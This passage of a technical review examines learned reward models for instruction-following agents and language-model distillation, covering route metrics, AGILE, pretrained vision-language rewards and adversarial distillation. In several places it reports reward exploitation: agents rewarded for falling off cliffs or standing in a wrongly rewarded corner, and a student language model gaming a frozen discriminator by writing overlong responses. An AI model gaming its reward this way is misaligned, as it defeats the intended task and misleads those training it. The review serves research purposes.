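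Decomposability requires a chain of links between every pair of states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state. For example, a house with a hall, a bedroom, a study and a kitchen in a ring, in that order, fails this condition if the agent must move to a neighbouring room at every step. From the hall or the study it can reach only the bedroom and the kitchen, and from those only the hall and the study, so no link joins the two pairs.

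Suppose the true reward is 1 in the bedroom and 0 elsewhere, and the learned reward adds 1 to the hall and the study and subtracts 0.99 from the bedroom and the kitchen. During training, the agent must alternate between these two pairs of rooms. With a discount factor of 0.99, each subtraction cancels the discounted addition that follows it, so the total changes by an amount that depends only on the starting room. Demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish the learned reward from the true one, even though both depend only on the state. If the agent can later stay where it is, the true reward favours staying in the bedroom, but the learned reward gives 0.01 per step there and 1 per step in the hall. The condition would have held if the agent had been free to stay in place during training.

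For instructions, the more serious limit is the assumption that the true reward depends only on the current state. This is false when an instruction refers to the starting position or the route, so the theorem doesn't apply to those instructions. Adding a memory to the state formally restores the assumption, but the reward then transfers only if the memory also records the right facts in the new environment.

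*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the same result, again only up to a constant. If the agent chooses when to stop, that constant introduces reward bias, and the theorem does not determine the direction of that bias.

Experiments without instructions support the idea that a state-only reward can still be useful after the robot's body changes. Using their method, AIRL, Fu, Luo and Levine trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. With a state-only reward, the new policy scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward and −58.8 for the policy that GAIL had trained on the intact robot. But restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the robot stays the same. On the HalfCheetah running task, with no transfer,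 AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,839 with one that also used actions.

AGILE's reward depends only on the state, which may have helped when the red squares were made immovable. AIRL's theorem on state-only rewards doesn't cover AGILE, however, because AGILE uses a different discriminator.

### What Room-to-Room cannot show

Room-to-Room's success rate checks only where the agent stops, so it doesn't show whether a learned reward captures the route. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017), which introduced the dataset, defines the task as following instructions to a goal location. Given a typical instruction such as "Walk past the fireplace and wait by the bed", an agent that never passes the fireplace still succeeds if it stops near the bed. LangGoalIRL's 35.7% in unseen buildings is therefore the share of attempts that ended in the right place.

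The problem is worse because each route is the shortest path to its goal. An agent that aims only for the goal may therefore accidentally appear to follow the instruction, as Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Stay on the Path*.

Jain and colleagues built a harder dataset, Room-for-Room, by joining pairs of routes where one ends near the start of the other, along with their instructions. The joined routes average about 20 metres, although their endpoints are only about 10 metres apart. Jain and colleagues also proposed a measure called coverage weighted by length score (CLS). For a reference route $R$ and the agent's route $P$, the coverage is

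$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(r,P)}{d_{th}}\right) ,$$

where $|R|$ is the number of viewpoints on the reference route, $d(r,P)$ is the distance from viewpoint $r$ to the nearest point the agent visited, and $d_{th}$ is the success distance of 3 metres. Coverage times the reference length gives the length $L$ that one would expect of the agent's route. If the agent actually walked a length $\ell$, then

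$$\mathrm{CLS} = \mathrm{PC}\cdot\frac{L}{L + |L - \ell|} .$$

For example, an instruction might describe a 12-metre route from a doorway out to a fireplace and back to a bed, with five viewpoints 3 metres apart. The agent instead walks 4 metres directly from the doorway to the bed. It visits the first and last viewpoints and misses the others by 3, 6 and 3 metres. Coverage is $(1 + 0.37 + 0.14 + 0.37 + 1)/5 \approx 0.57$, the expected length is 6.9 metres, and CLS is 0.40. Success weighted by path length (SPL), a common measure that multiplies success by the shortest distance over the distance walked, gives this agent the maximum score of 1. An agent that follows the instruction exactly gets a CLS of 1 but an SPL of only 0.33.

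CLS takes no account of order, since coverage uses only the nearest point visited. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, proposed a measure that does. Dynamic time warping matches the viewpoints of the two routes in order, lets one viewpoint match several, and finds the matching with the smallest total distance, $\mathrm{DTW}(R,P)$. The normalised version is

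$$\mathrm{nDTW} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathrm{DTW}(R,P)}{|R|\, d_{th}}\right) .$$

In the example the smallest total is $0 + 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12$ metres, so nDTW is $\exp(-12/15) \approx 0.45$. A variant called SDTW sets the score to zero if the agent doesn't stop near the goal.

To check these measures against human judgement, Ilharco and colleagues showed nine people a reference path with five alternatives and asked which alternative they would prefer a robot to take if told to follow the reference. Leaving out ties, nDTW matched their rankings better than CLS did on 162 sets of paths and worse on 46. SDTW matched them better than plain success did on 219 sets and worse on 16. Because the question was about following a path, the results show that nDTW captures what people mean by following one, but they don't measure how much people care about the route in practice.

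### Agents rewarded for the goal alone

Jain and colleagues trained two navigation agents with programmed rewards. One received a goal reward for each step that brought it closer to the goal, plus 1 for stopping near it. The other received a route reward only at the end, equal to 1 for success plus the CLS of the whole route, so this was a trajectory reward. They tested both agents in unseen Room-for-Room buildings with the full instruction, only its last five tokens, or no instruction.

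| Agent | Instruction | Success | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | – | 13.8% | 22.3% |
| Goal reward | full | 28.6% | 20.4% |
| Goal reward | last five tokens | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| Goal reward | none | 19.0% | 17.4% |
| Route reward | full | 26.1% | 34.6% |
| Route reward | last five tokens | 18.9% | 25.3% |
| Route reward | none | 15.5% | 23.0% |

The goal-rewarded agent followed the route no better than a random walk, and removing nearly all of the instruction did not change its CLS. The route-rewarded agent's CLS fell 9 points when it had only the last five tokens, so it was using the earlier ones. The goal-rewarded agent still had the higher SPL, at 10.2% against 7.7%, even though it followed the route less closely. On the original Room-to-Room, where the described path is the shortest path, the two agents had similar success rates and CLS.

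The size of this effect is uncertain. Ilharco and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own implementation and a route reward based on nDTW. On Room-for-Room, their goal-rewarded agent reached a CLS of 33.4%, compared with 20.4% for the earlier agent, and their route-rewarded agent reached 35.4%. The CLS gap between the two rewards was 2 points instead of 14, and the nDTW gap was 3.5 points. Rewarding the route still helped, but the earlier agent's near-total neglect of the instruction was probably due in large part to how it was trained.

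Both route rewards compare the agent's path with a stored reference path, which an agent with only an instruction doesn't have. A learned trajectory reward could replace that comparison, but a final-state discriminator could not, because even a perfect one would at best reproduce the part of the goal reward given for stopping in the right place. LangGoalIRL falls between the two, since its reward trains on every step of the expert's route. Measuring its nDTW on Room-for-Room would show how much of the route it captures, and would need no new annotation.

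Route measures have since become standard, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) includes both nDTW and SDTW. However, success and SPL are still often the primary measures. *SpaceVLN* (2026) uses them this way even on *Room-Across-Room* (2020), a dataset that includes more paths to counter known biases in earlier datasets.

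Recent reinforcement learning work on navigation also focuses on the goal. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, train goal-directed policies to find effective routes beyond the expert's. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveVLN*, reward the agent only for stopping within 3 metres of the goal, by an amount that depends on the remaining distance $d$. (Their printed formula multiplies the reward by $d/3$, which would give no reward for stopping exactly at the goal. They probably meant $1 - d/3$, the form Ilharco and colleagues used.) This raised success on Room-to-Room in continuous space from 38.5% to 50.1%. On Room-Across-Room, their agent succeeded slightly more often than NaVILA, a larger model (50.7% against 49.3%), but followed the routes slightly less closely (nDTW of 58.1% against 58.8%). These differences are too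 small to show that the goal reward caused them.

Some instructions come with rules that apply along the way. *Rule-VLN* (2026) measures a constraint violation rate, which is the number of rules the agent breaks divided by the number of steps it spends near a sign that imposes one. An agent that spends eight steps near such signs and breaks two rules scores 0.25. A final-state reward would be the same for this agent as for one that reached the same state without breaking any rules.

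## Sample efficiency compared with programmed rewards

Even a rule about the route an agent takes can have a programmed reward if someone writes the code for it. A learned reward replaces that work with expert examples. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the number of environment steps, which are the actions the agent takes while it practises, and the number of expert examples, which a programmed reward doesn't need.

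In AGILE's grid world, the agent needed fewer environment steps with the learned reward than with the programmed one. One would expect it to need more, because the reward model first has to learn what the programmed reward already contains.

### AGILE's learning curves

Bahdanau and colleagues trained every agent on GridLU-Relations for 500 million steps and averaged the results over five runs. AGILE learned faster than the baseline, which used the same A3C policy and settings but got its reward from the programmed check.

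A stronger baseline adds a task called reward prediction, in which the agent replays states from its own past and predicts whether a reward came next. This trains the network to connect instructions with finished arrangements even when rewards are rare. With the extra task, the agent trained on the programmed reward reached 99.9% and learned about as fast as AGILE, which reached 99.5%. The version of AGILE that read instructions as plain tokens also trained almost as fast as a programmed-reward agent with the same network and the extra task.

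AGILE's advantage in environment steps disappears against a better baseline. Matching a perfect reward with a learned one is still a good result, because it's harder than it sounds. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that learned rewards save steps.

Both agents needed a very large number of steps. At 30 steps per episode, 500 million steps is nearly 17 million episodes. A physical robot taking one step a second would need almost 16 years to take that many.

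### The cost in examples

Bahdanau and colleagues also trained AGILE with expert datasets of different sizes to measure how many examples it needs. With 8,000 examples, about eight per instruction, its success rate reached about 60%. It needed about 130,000 examples, or roughly 130 per instruction, to reach its best performance.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because, for each dataset size, Bahdanau and colleagues report the highest success rate at any point in training. A discriminator that memorised a small dataset could make the policy deteriorate later, and the peak rate would not show this. Someone without a programmed reward also couldn't tell when the policy had peaked, and might stop training too early or too late.

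A program generated the examples, but if a person had taken ten seconds to produce each one, 130,000 would have taken about 360 hours, or nine working weeks, and 8,000 would have taken about 22 hours. A programmer would probably finish the reward much sooner for a grid whose contents code can read exactly. Collecting examples makes more sense when the reward is hard to program, and when one dataset covers many instructions. AGILE did as well on the 10% of instructions held out of training as on the rest, so an instruction that recombines familiar words may need no examples of its own.

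### Were the early mistakes a curriculum?

Surprisingly, agents learned faster from an approximation of the programmed reward than from the programmed reward itself. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect this was because of early false positives, which may have served as a curriculum. The false positive rate was 20–50% during the first 20 million steps.

A partly trained reward model could speed up learning by rewarding an easier goal first. If a red circle and a blue square are placed at random in two cells of a 5×5 grid, the circle is directly above the square in 20 of the 600 possible layouts, and the two are adjacent in 80. A reward model that has learned "next to" but not yet "above" therefore accepts four times as many layouts as one that has learned "above". Once the agent has learned to bring the right blocks together, it only has to learn the direction. Its incorrect arrangements enter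 the replay buffer, and the discriminator learns to reject them.

The learning curves support part of this explanation. AGILE and the plain baseline differed only in their rewards, and AGILE's reward model rarely withheld a reward the agent had earned, so unless chance produced the difference, the undeserved rewards must have caused the faster learning. The curves don't show why those rewards helped. The reward model's change from lenient to strict may have mattered, as the word "curriculum" suggests. The rewards may instead have helped because they went to near misses, in which case a reward model that stayed lenient for longer might have done just as well early on. Or perhaps any extra reward would have encouraged the agent to move blocks about.

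An experiment could separate these possibilities. One would save copies of the reward model throughout an AGILE run, then train new policies on the programmed reward plus the saved models' false positives, under three conditions:

- The saved models appear in their original order, so the reward becomes stricter over time.
- The same models appear in shuffled order, which keeps the near misses but removes the progression.
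- Random states earn undeserved rewards, at the same rate as in the original run.

If the curriculum hypothesis is right, the original order should do clearly better than the other two. Repeating the test with reward prediction switched on would show whether the effect matters once the baseline is good.

Undeserved rewards usually harm performance. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents on three games with rare rewards and found that the agents did worse with added rewards from models that compare behaviour with written instructions. On a hard sequence of navigation tasks, agents trained with the two reward models scored 12.4 and 19.4, compared with 24.9 for an agent trained without them. In another of the games, agents received rewards even for falling off a cliff.

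To find out which kind of error was responsible, Huang and colleagues started from a perfect reward for each subgoal. In one version they removed some of the correct rewards, and in the other they kept them all but added small one-off rewards of 0.1 in places unrelated to the instruction. The added rewards hurt learning more than the missing ones.

Huang and colleagues' results don't contradict the curriculum hypothesis, because the errors they studied differed from AGILE's. Their reward models stayed fixed while the agent trained, so mistakes the agent learned to exploit were never corrected. AGILE's discriminator trains on the agent's latest states, so it can learn to stop rewarding such mistakes. Huang and colleagues also spread their artificial errors over the map instead of clustering them around near misses. They acknowledge that rewarding partly correct behaviour may sometimes help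 exploration, and that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm. Early false positives probably help only if they lie close to the goal and don't last.

### AGILE in simulated houses

Fu and colleagues tested AGILE on a harder problem, for which they built 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts. About half were navigation tasks such as "go to the cup", and the rest were pick-and-place tasks such as "move the cup to the bed". The agent had 30 steps to complete each task. The reward models received four first-person images, one in each compass direction, with every pixel labeled with the type of object it showed. There were 10 demonstrations per task.

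Their version of AGILE kept the filter against false negatives, with $\rho$ at 25%, but trained its policy with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action from the agent's experience. Most of the other methods used an exact solver, which computes the best policy from a full map of the house without trial and error. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
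|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE with DQN | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| GAIL with exact solver | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| Fu and colleagues' method, exact solver | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Model fitted to the true reward, exact solver | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

The last row is an upper reference point, a model trained on the true reward values, which would not be available in practice. Even with this model, the agent reached the goal in only two thirds of the tasks in new houses, so a good part of the difficulty was recognising objects and places from small images.

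AGILE's low totals combine very different results for pick-and-place and navigation. It never succeeded at a pick-and-place task, even in training. On navigation, it reached 40.9% on training tasks and 30.6% in new houses, where GAIL with the exact solver reached 35.4% and Fu and colleagues' method reached 39.4%. A task such as picking up the cup and putting it on the bed takes a long chain of correct actions, which an untrained agent almost never completes by luck, so the discriminator has no near misses to learn from.

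GAIL's row shows that adversarial training was not the main problem. Its discriminator matched Fu and colleagues' non-adversarial method on training tasks and nearly matched it on new ones. It fell eight points behind in new houses, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the discriminator not being a true reward function. An adversarial reward thus seems to transfer somewhat less well, but the shortfall is much smaller than AGILE's.

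### What DQN did with a good reward

Fu and colleagues then ran DQN on the two best rewards from their study. This separates the quality of a reward from the difficulty of learning from it. Some runs added shaping, a bonus computed from the exact value of each state, so the agent could immediately tell good moves from bad ones.

| Reward and policy learning | Training tasks | New tasks | New houses |
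|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues' reward, exact solver | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Fu and colleagues' reward, DQN with shaping | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| Fu and colleagues' reward, DQN alone | 8.0% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Fitted reward, exact solver | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |
| Fitted reward, DQN with shaping | 54.7% | 58.9% | 57.5% |
| Fitted reward, DQN alone | 7.5% | 8.3% | 9.2% |

DQN without shaping scored about 8% with either reward. The fitted reward was far better, but the agent reached rewarded states too rarely for this to matter. Shaping made the fitted reward effective, but computing the shaping term requires the same full map as the exact solver, so it doesn't solve the problem for an agent in an unfamiliar house.

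Shaping helped much less with the reward learned from demonstrations, and Fu and colleagues suspect that noise in the learned reward is the cause. For example, a learned reward might give 10 at the fruit bowl and, by mistake, 0.1 in a corner of the hallway. Thirty steps in the corner are worth about 2.6 after discounting, so an exact solver still goes to the bowl. But an agent that has never come across the bowl learns to stand in the corner. A learned reward can therefore be good enough for an exact solver and still be nearly useless to an agent that learns by trial and error.

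AGILE's 18.0% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether AGILE's test figures come from the DQN policy or from an exact solver applied to its finished reward model. If they come from DQN, AGILE did better than Fu and colleagues' own reward under the same algorithm, and most of its gap in the first table comes from the solver. If they come from the exact solver, the reward model was poor, probably because it was trained against a policy that rarely succeeded.

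### Why AGILE's results differ so much

AGILE also did badly in Room-to-Room, as Zhou and Small found. The three studies differed in almost everything that could matter.

| | GridLU-Relations | Simulated houses | Room-to-Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on training instructions or in seen buildings | 99.5% | 18.0% | 23.1% |
| Expert goal states | about 130,000 | about 10,000 | 14,025 |
| Environment steps | 500 million | not reported | 1 million |
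| Policy algorithm | A3C | DQN | soft actor-critic |
| What the reward model sees | the whole grid from above | four labelled first-person images | photographs, plus a summary of earlier views |

(The 10,000 assumes that each demonstration in the houses supplied one goal state.)

Difficulty with exploration is the best-supported explanation for AGILE's poor results in the houses. DQN failed there even with a reward fitted to the truth, so AGILE was unlikely to do well. Exploration is much easier in the grid. In about a quarter of its episodes, the agent only has to move into position without carrying anything. About one random layout in thirty already satisfies an instruction that names two particular blocks. An untrained agent therefore reaches finished states regularly, and it receives rewards even more often because the reward model is lenient early in training.

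For Room-to-Room, the number of steps is probably the bigger handicap. In the grid, AGILE's reward model still gave many undeserved rewards for 20 million steps, so a run of one million steps would have ended before the reward model settled. Photographs of buildings are also harder to learn from than coloured blocks.

The shortage of examples probably hurt performance in both later studies. In the grid, 8,000 examples gave a success rate of about 60%, and the houses and Room-to-Room supplied only slightly more, with far more varied images. But the shortage can't be the only cause, because GAIL with the exact solver did well in the houses using demonstrations of the same tasks.

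DQN failed in the houses even though its input included the agent's exact position and direction and whether the agent was holding the object, so the policy had no perception problem. The learned reward models did have one, and a common error was to reward the agent for reaching the target while still carrying the object.

The two studies also did not test the original AGILE system. Both used a version of it as a baseline for the researchers' own method, and baselines usually get less tuning. Fu and colleagues kept the 25% rate that had worked in the grid. When an agent almost always fails, such a low rate discards many of the near misses that the discriminator could learn from.

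The three results are compatible. AGILE can match a programmed reward when an untrained agent often succeeds by chance and when steps and examples are plentiful. Like a programmed reward, it has no mechanism for finding the first success.

### Rewards from pretrained models

Since 2025, many researchers have trained one large reward model on data from many robots and tasks, then applied it to a new task with few or no examples. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a model that takes two images and a goal in words and outputs how much progress the robot made between the images and whether the task is done. On four real manipulation tasks, training with this reward raised success from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes.

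That is a tiny number compared with AGILE's 17 million episodes, but the comparison is uneven because the robot's policy was already pretrained. It succeeded nearly a third of the time, so it received rewards from the start. Much of the reduction in steps probably comes from the policy, and the rest from rewarding partial progress.

Newer reward models share some problems with older ones, including false positives. *VLAW* (2026) describes a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that judges videos of robot attempts. When asked for a plain yes or no, it labelled too many failures as successes. In a check on 40 hand-labelled attempts, counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these errors. AGILE's threshold of 0.5 serves the same purpose, but it could be lower because AGILE's reward model kept learning.

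*Beyond Pixels* (2026) adds that the scores of general vision-language models are not smooth from one robot state to the next, and small inconsistencies can send exploration in the wrong direction. Models trained on large robot datasets score more accurately, but can fail when a familiar task looks different. In their benchmark, Lee and colleagues found that no existing vision-language model did well across all tasks.

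Many of these systems also keep part of the programmed reward. *MARVL* (2026) describes a common reward that gives the agent 1 for success and 0 otherwise, plus a weighted score from a vision-language model. The score guides the agent towards the goal, but a separate check still has to confirm that the agent reached it.

*Rewarding DINO* (2026) is closer to Fu and colleagues' fitted reward. It trains a compact model on data from 24 simulated manipulation tasks to learn their reward functions instead of imitating particular trajectories. The model takes camera images and an instruction as input, and needs little enough compute to replace a hand-written reward. It generalised to new settings, including real ones. People presumably still have to write the rewards for the training tasks once.

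Language models can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to hand over a mug according to preferences such as "stay away from the laptop". Their language model uses the instruction to mark which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training then penalises the reward model whenever random changes to the irrelevant numbers alter its output. This needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier non-adversarial language-conditioned methods in the style of Fu and colleagues. The method requires a scene description with named parts, so it wouldn't apply directly to a discriminator that takes photographs as input.

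### A direct comparison with generated code

Language models can now write programmed rewards, which weakens the original argument for learning a reward. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model a few expert trajectories and some random behaviour, and prompted it to write a Python function that scores expert states higher. The method keeps the best functions, shows the language model the states they score wrongly, and asks for improved versions. It judges the functions by AIRL's discriminator objective, so each one is in effect a discriminator written in code.

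They compared the resulting programs with GAIL in BabyAI, the grid world that Żołna and colleagues used. Their GAIL discriminator was a small vision-language model whose positive examples were only the final states of expert trajectories, as in AGILE. It had 2,000 expert trajectories per task, while the code search had eight. All the policies trained with the same algorithm for 10 million steps.

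| Task | Programmed reward | GAIL | Generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Go to a named door | 74% | 37% | 99% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 21% | 0% | 26% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| One reward for many tasks | 95% | 31% | 92% |

The generated code nearly matched the programmed reward when a single function had to cover many instructions, and GAIL reached a third of that. On the door task, the code beat the programmed reward. Many of the generated functions give partial credit for getting closer to the goal, while BabyAI's own reward is given only on success. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that AGILE had the same advantage, but here a person can read the code and see where the partial credit comes from.

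The comparison favours the code, though, because the generated functions read the grid as a table of numbers giving each object's type and colour, whereas GAIL's discriminator worked from images. On four simulated robots without instructions, where the code also reads numbers, the gap was much smaller. GAIL with 200 demonstrations scored 6,521 on the humanoid against 5,921 for the best generated code, and trailed it by 4% to 11% on the other three. Sapora and colleagues also don't describe any filter against false negatives in their GAIL baseline. The remedies that Żołna and colleagues tested in BabyAI greatly reduced the number of demonstrations a discriminator needed, so a stronger adversarial baseline was available.

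Generated code also has the same limits as programmed rewards. Sapora and colleagues give "navigate to the cat" as an instruction that is hard to check in code when the input is raw images. Their programs sometimes missed part of the instruction, such as the order in which the agent should open two doors. The researchers suggest letting the code call trained image recognisers, or using a small neural network for one hard part of the reward.

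### Progress learned from videos

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, compared a discriminator with other learned rewards on camera images, which is a fairer test of perception. They used ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with 100 expert videos per task and no recorded actions. Their reward model learns to predict how far apart two frames of a video are. For frames $u$ and $v$ of a video with $T$ frames, the target is

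$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1} .$$

In a video of 101 frames, going from frame 30 to frame 50 counts as 0.2, and going back counts as −0.2. The reversed pairs serve as negative examples, and none of them come from the agent, so its successes can't be labelled as failures. During reinforcement learning, the frozen model scores each pair of neighbouring frames, so the agent gets a positive reward for progress and a negative one for undoing it.

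After 200,000 steps per task, this reward had the highest success rate on nine of the ten tasks, beating both a discriminator that compares the agent's observations with the expert's and the tasks' own hand-written reward, which gives partial credit for progress. Liu and colleagues think the hand-written reward offers too little guidance before the arm touches the object. As with AGILE and its plain baseline, agents learned faster from a learned reward than from a programmed one.

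Every reinforcement learning method in this comparison, including the discriminator, also received a programmed success signal. The results therefore measure how well each learned reward guides an agent that already has a success check. The tasks had no instructions. The method also has trouble with back-and-forth movements, in which the same view occurs at different stages of the task. An instruction such as "open the drawer, put the cup in and close it again" would cause this trouble unless the model also received earlier frames.

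No published study seems to have compared a pretrained vision-language reward with an adversarial, instruction-conditioned discriminator on the same instructions, images and number of steps. Sapora and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it compares a reward written as code with a discriminator and gives them different inputs. BabyAI would be a convenient place to run the missing comparison because its programmed reward could score both methods.

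## Discriminators as reward models for language models

Answering a prompt is also a way of following an instruction. The language model's state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the episode ends with the response. The parts of adversarial training carry over directly:

| Instruction-following agent | Language model |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Prompt |
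| Expert trajectory | Response from a stronger model or a person |
| Rollout | Response from the model in training |
| Discriminator's score, used as reward | Score for the whole response, given the prompt |
| Behavioural cloning | Supervised fine-tuning on the expert's responses |

Text avoids some of the difficulties of robots and grid worlds. The last state of a response contains every token the model wrote, so a reward computed from that state can evaluate the whole trajectory. Text also has no camera angle or body to reveal who produced an example, although writing style can. But the discriminator's gradient still can't pass through the sampling of tokens, so its score has to serve as a reward, as in GAIL.

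### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Distillation trains a small language model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one, the teacher. Companies that sell access to their strongest models usually keep the weights and token probabilities private, so the student has only the teacher's text to learn from. The standard method, sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD), fine-tunes the student on the teacher's responses. This is behavioural cloning, so the student never gets feedback on its own mistakes.

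Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, added that feedback with a method they call Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). Its discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into a score $D(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The score can be any number, and the discriminator learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. For a teacher response $y_T$ and a student response $y_S$, its loss is

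$$L_D = -\log \sigma\big(D(x,y_T) - D(x,y_S)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, named after a 1952 model of paired comparisons. If the teacher's response scores 2 and the student's 1, the loss is 0.31. It rises to 0.69 if the scores are equal and to 1.31 if they are swapped.

Training goes as follows:

1. Collect responses from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, to 200,000 prompts from a public set of conversations between people and chatbots, LMSYS-Chat.
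2. Warm up both networks for one pass through the data. The student fine-tunes on the teacher's responses, and the discriminator learns to score those responses above the student's.
3. Take a batch of 256 prompts and sample eight student responses to each.
4. Score the responses and update the student by reinforcement learning.
5. Pair each student response with the teacher's response to the same prompt, and update the discriminator.
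6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for two more passes through the data.

The reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, compares the eight responses with one another. If $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} ,$$

and the student becomes more likely to write responses with positive advantages. With four responses scoring 0, 1, 1 and 2, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Adding 10 to every score or doubling them all would leave these numbers unchanged. Much of the trouble with turning scores into rewards therefore disappears. The sign of the reward doesn't matter, and because it arrives once per response, the student can't collect more of it just by writing for longer.

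### Results against supervised distillation

GPT-4o scored each student response by writing a reference answer and marking both out of ten. The reported figure is the student's mark as a percentage of the two marks combined, so 50 means the student matched GPT-4o. If the reference earns 8, a rise from 50 to 51.5 means the student's mark rose from 8 to about 8.5. The "other sets" columns average the results on three test sets from outside the training data.

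| Student | LMSYS: before | SeqKD | GAD | Other sets: before | SeqKD | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

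B stands for billions of parameters. The teacher scored 51.7 on LMSYS and 49.8 on the other sets, so the largest student slightly exceeded it. In almost all the comparisons, human raters preferred GAD's responses more than half the time, and they preferred the alternative less than 30% of the time. The students' scores are probably a little high, because Ye and colleagues saved many versions of each student and picked the one with the best GPT-4o score among those with acceptable response lengths.

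The gains depend on the student and discriminator staying evenly matched. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7B student scored 49.0 on LMSYS, slightly worse than SeqKD. Without the student's warm-up, it scored 49.7, which Ye and colleagues attribute to its responses being too easy to tell from the teacher's. Giving the 3B student a larger, 7B discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. Warm-up may matter less when the discriminator receives other inputs. *TAD*, which applies the idea to robots, skips the discriminator's warm-up and starts from a student trained on a different set of demonstrations.

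Ye and colleagues also trained a discriminator for two passes on the responses of a warmed-up student, then froze it and used it as the reward model. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting a weakness in the frozen discriminator, and its responses grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average. With a discriminator that kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. This comparison supports the adversarial design more directly than anything in the grid-world experiments, where the frozen reward model only had to help a policy that could already do most of the task.

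### Keeping old responses as negatives

GAD's discriminator trains only on the student's latest responses. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* argues that this makes the reward keep changing. Suppose the student answers a question with an invented fact, the discriminator learns to score that answer low, and the student switches to refusing to answer. The invented fact then no longer appears in the discriminator's training data, so the discriminator may stop scoring it low, and the student can go back to it.

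The proposed remedy stores 4,096 recent comparisons, each with a prompt, the teacher's response and a student's response. Half of each discriminator batch comes from this store. These comparisons replace new ones, so training the discriminator takes no extra compute. The student still trains only on new responses.

The experiments used GPT-5-Chat responses to about 192,000 prompts, three paired runs for each student, and three language models as judges. The table averages results over the same kinds of test sets that Ye and colleagues used.

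| Student | Judge | SeqKD | GAD | GAD with stored negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Stored negatives improved on GAD by 1 to 2 points on average, and scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set. These combinations share prompts and responses, so they are far from independent, but the direction is convincing. GAD's lead over SeqKD is less consistent in this independent rerun, ranging from 0.1 to 2.4 points depending on the judge and student.

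The discriminator also became steadier. In one run of 748 updates, its accuracy on fresh pairs fell below 50% once with stored negatives and six times without them. The paper's theory is weaker support. The paper proves that stored negatives reduce the error in the learned reward if they reduce noise by more than the bias that old data adds, but it assumes this condition holds.

AGILE's replay buffer does a similar job, but it holds 100,000 of the agent's states and supplies all the negatives, while the language-model version keeps half of its negatives fresh. The language-model store holds 4,096 comparisons, which cover only about 16 training steps, so it can't preserve failures from early in training. The most important difference is that AGILE discards the three quarters of its negatives that the discriminator scores highest. The language-model store has no such filter, so it can prevent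 forgetting but doesn't address good responses labelled as negatives.

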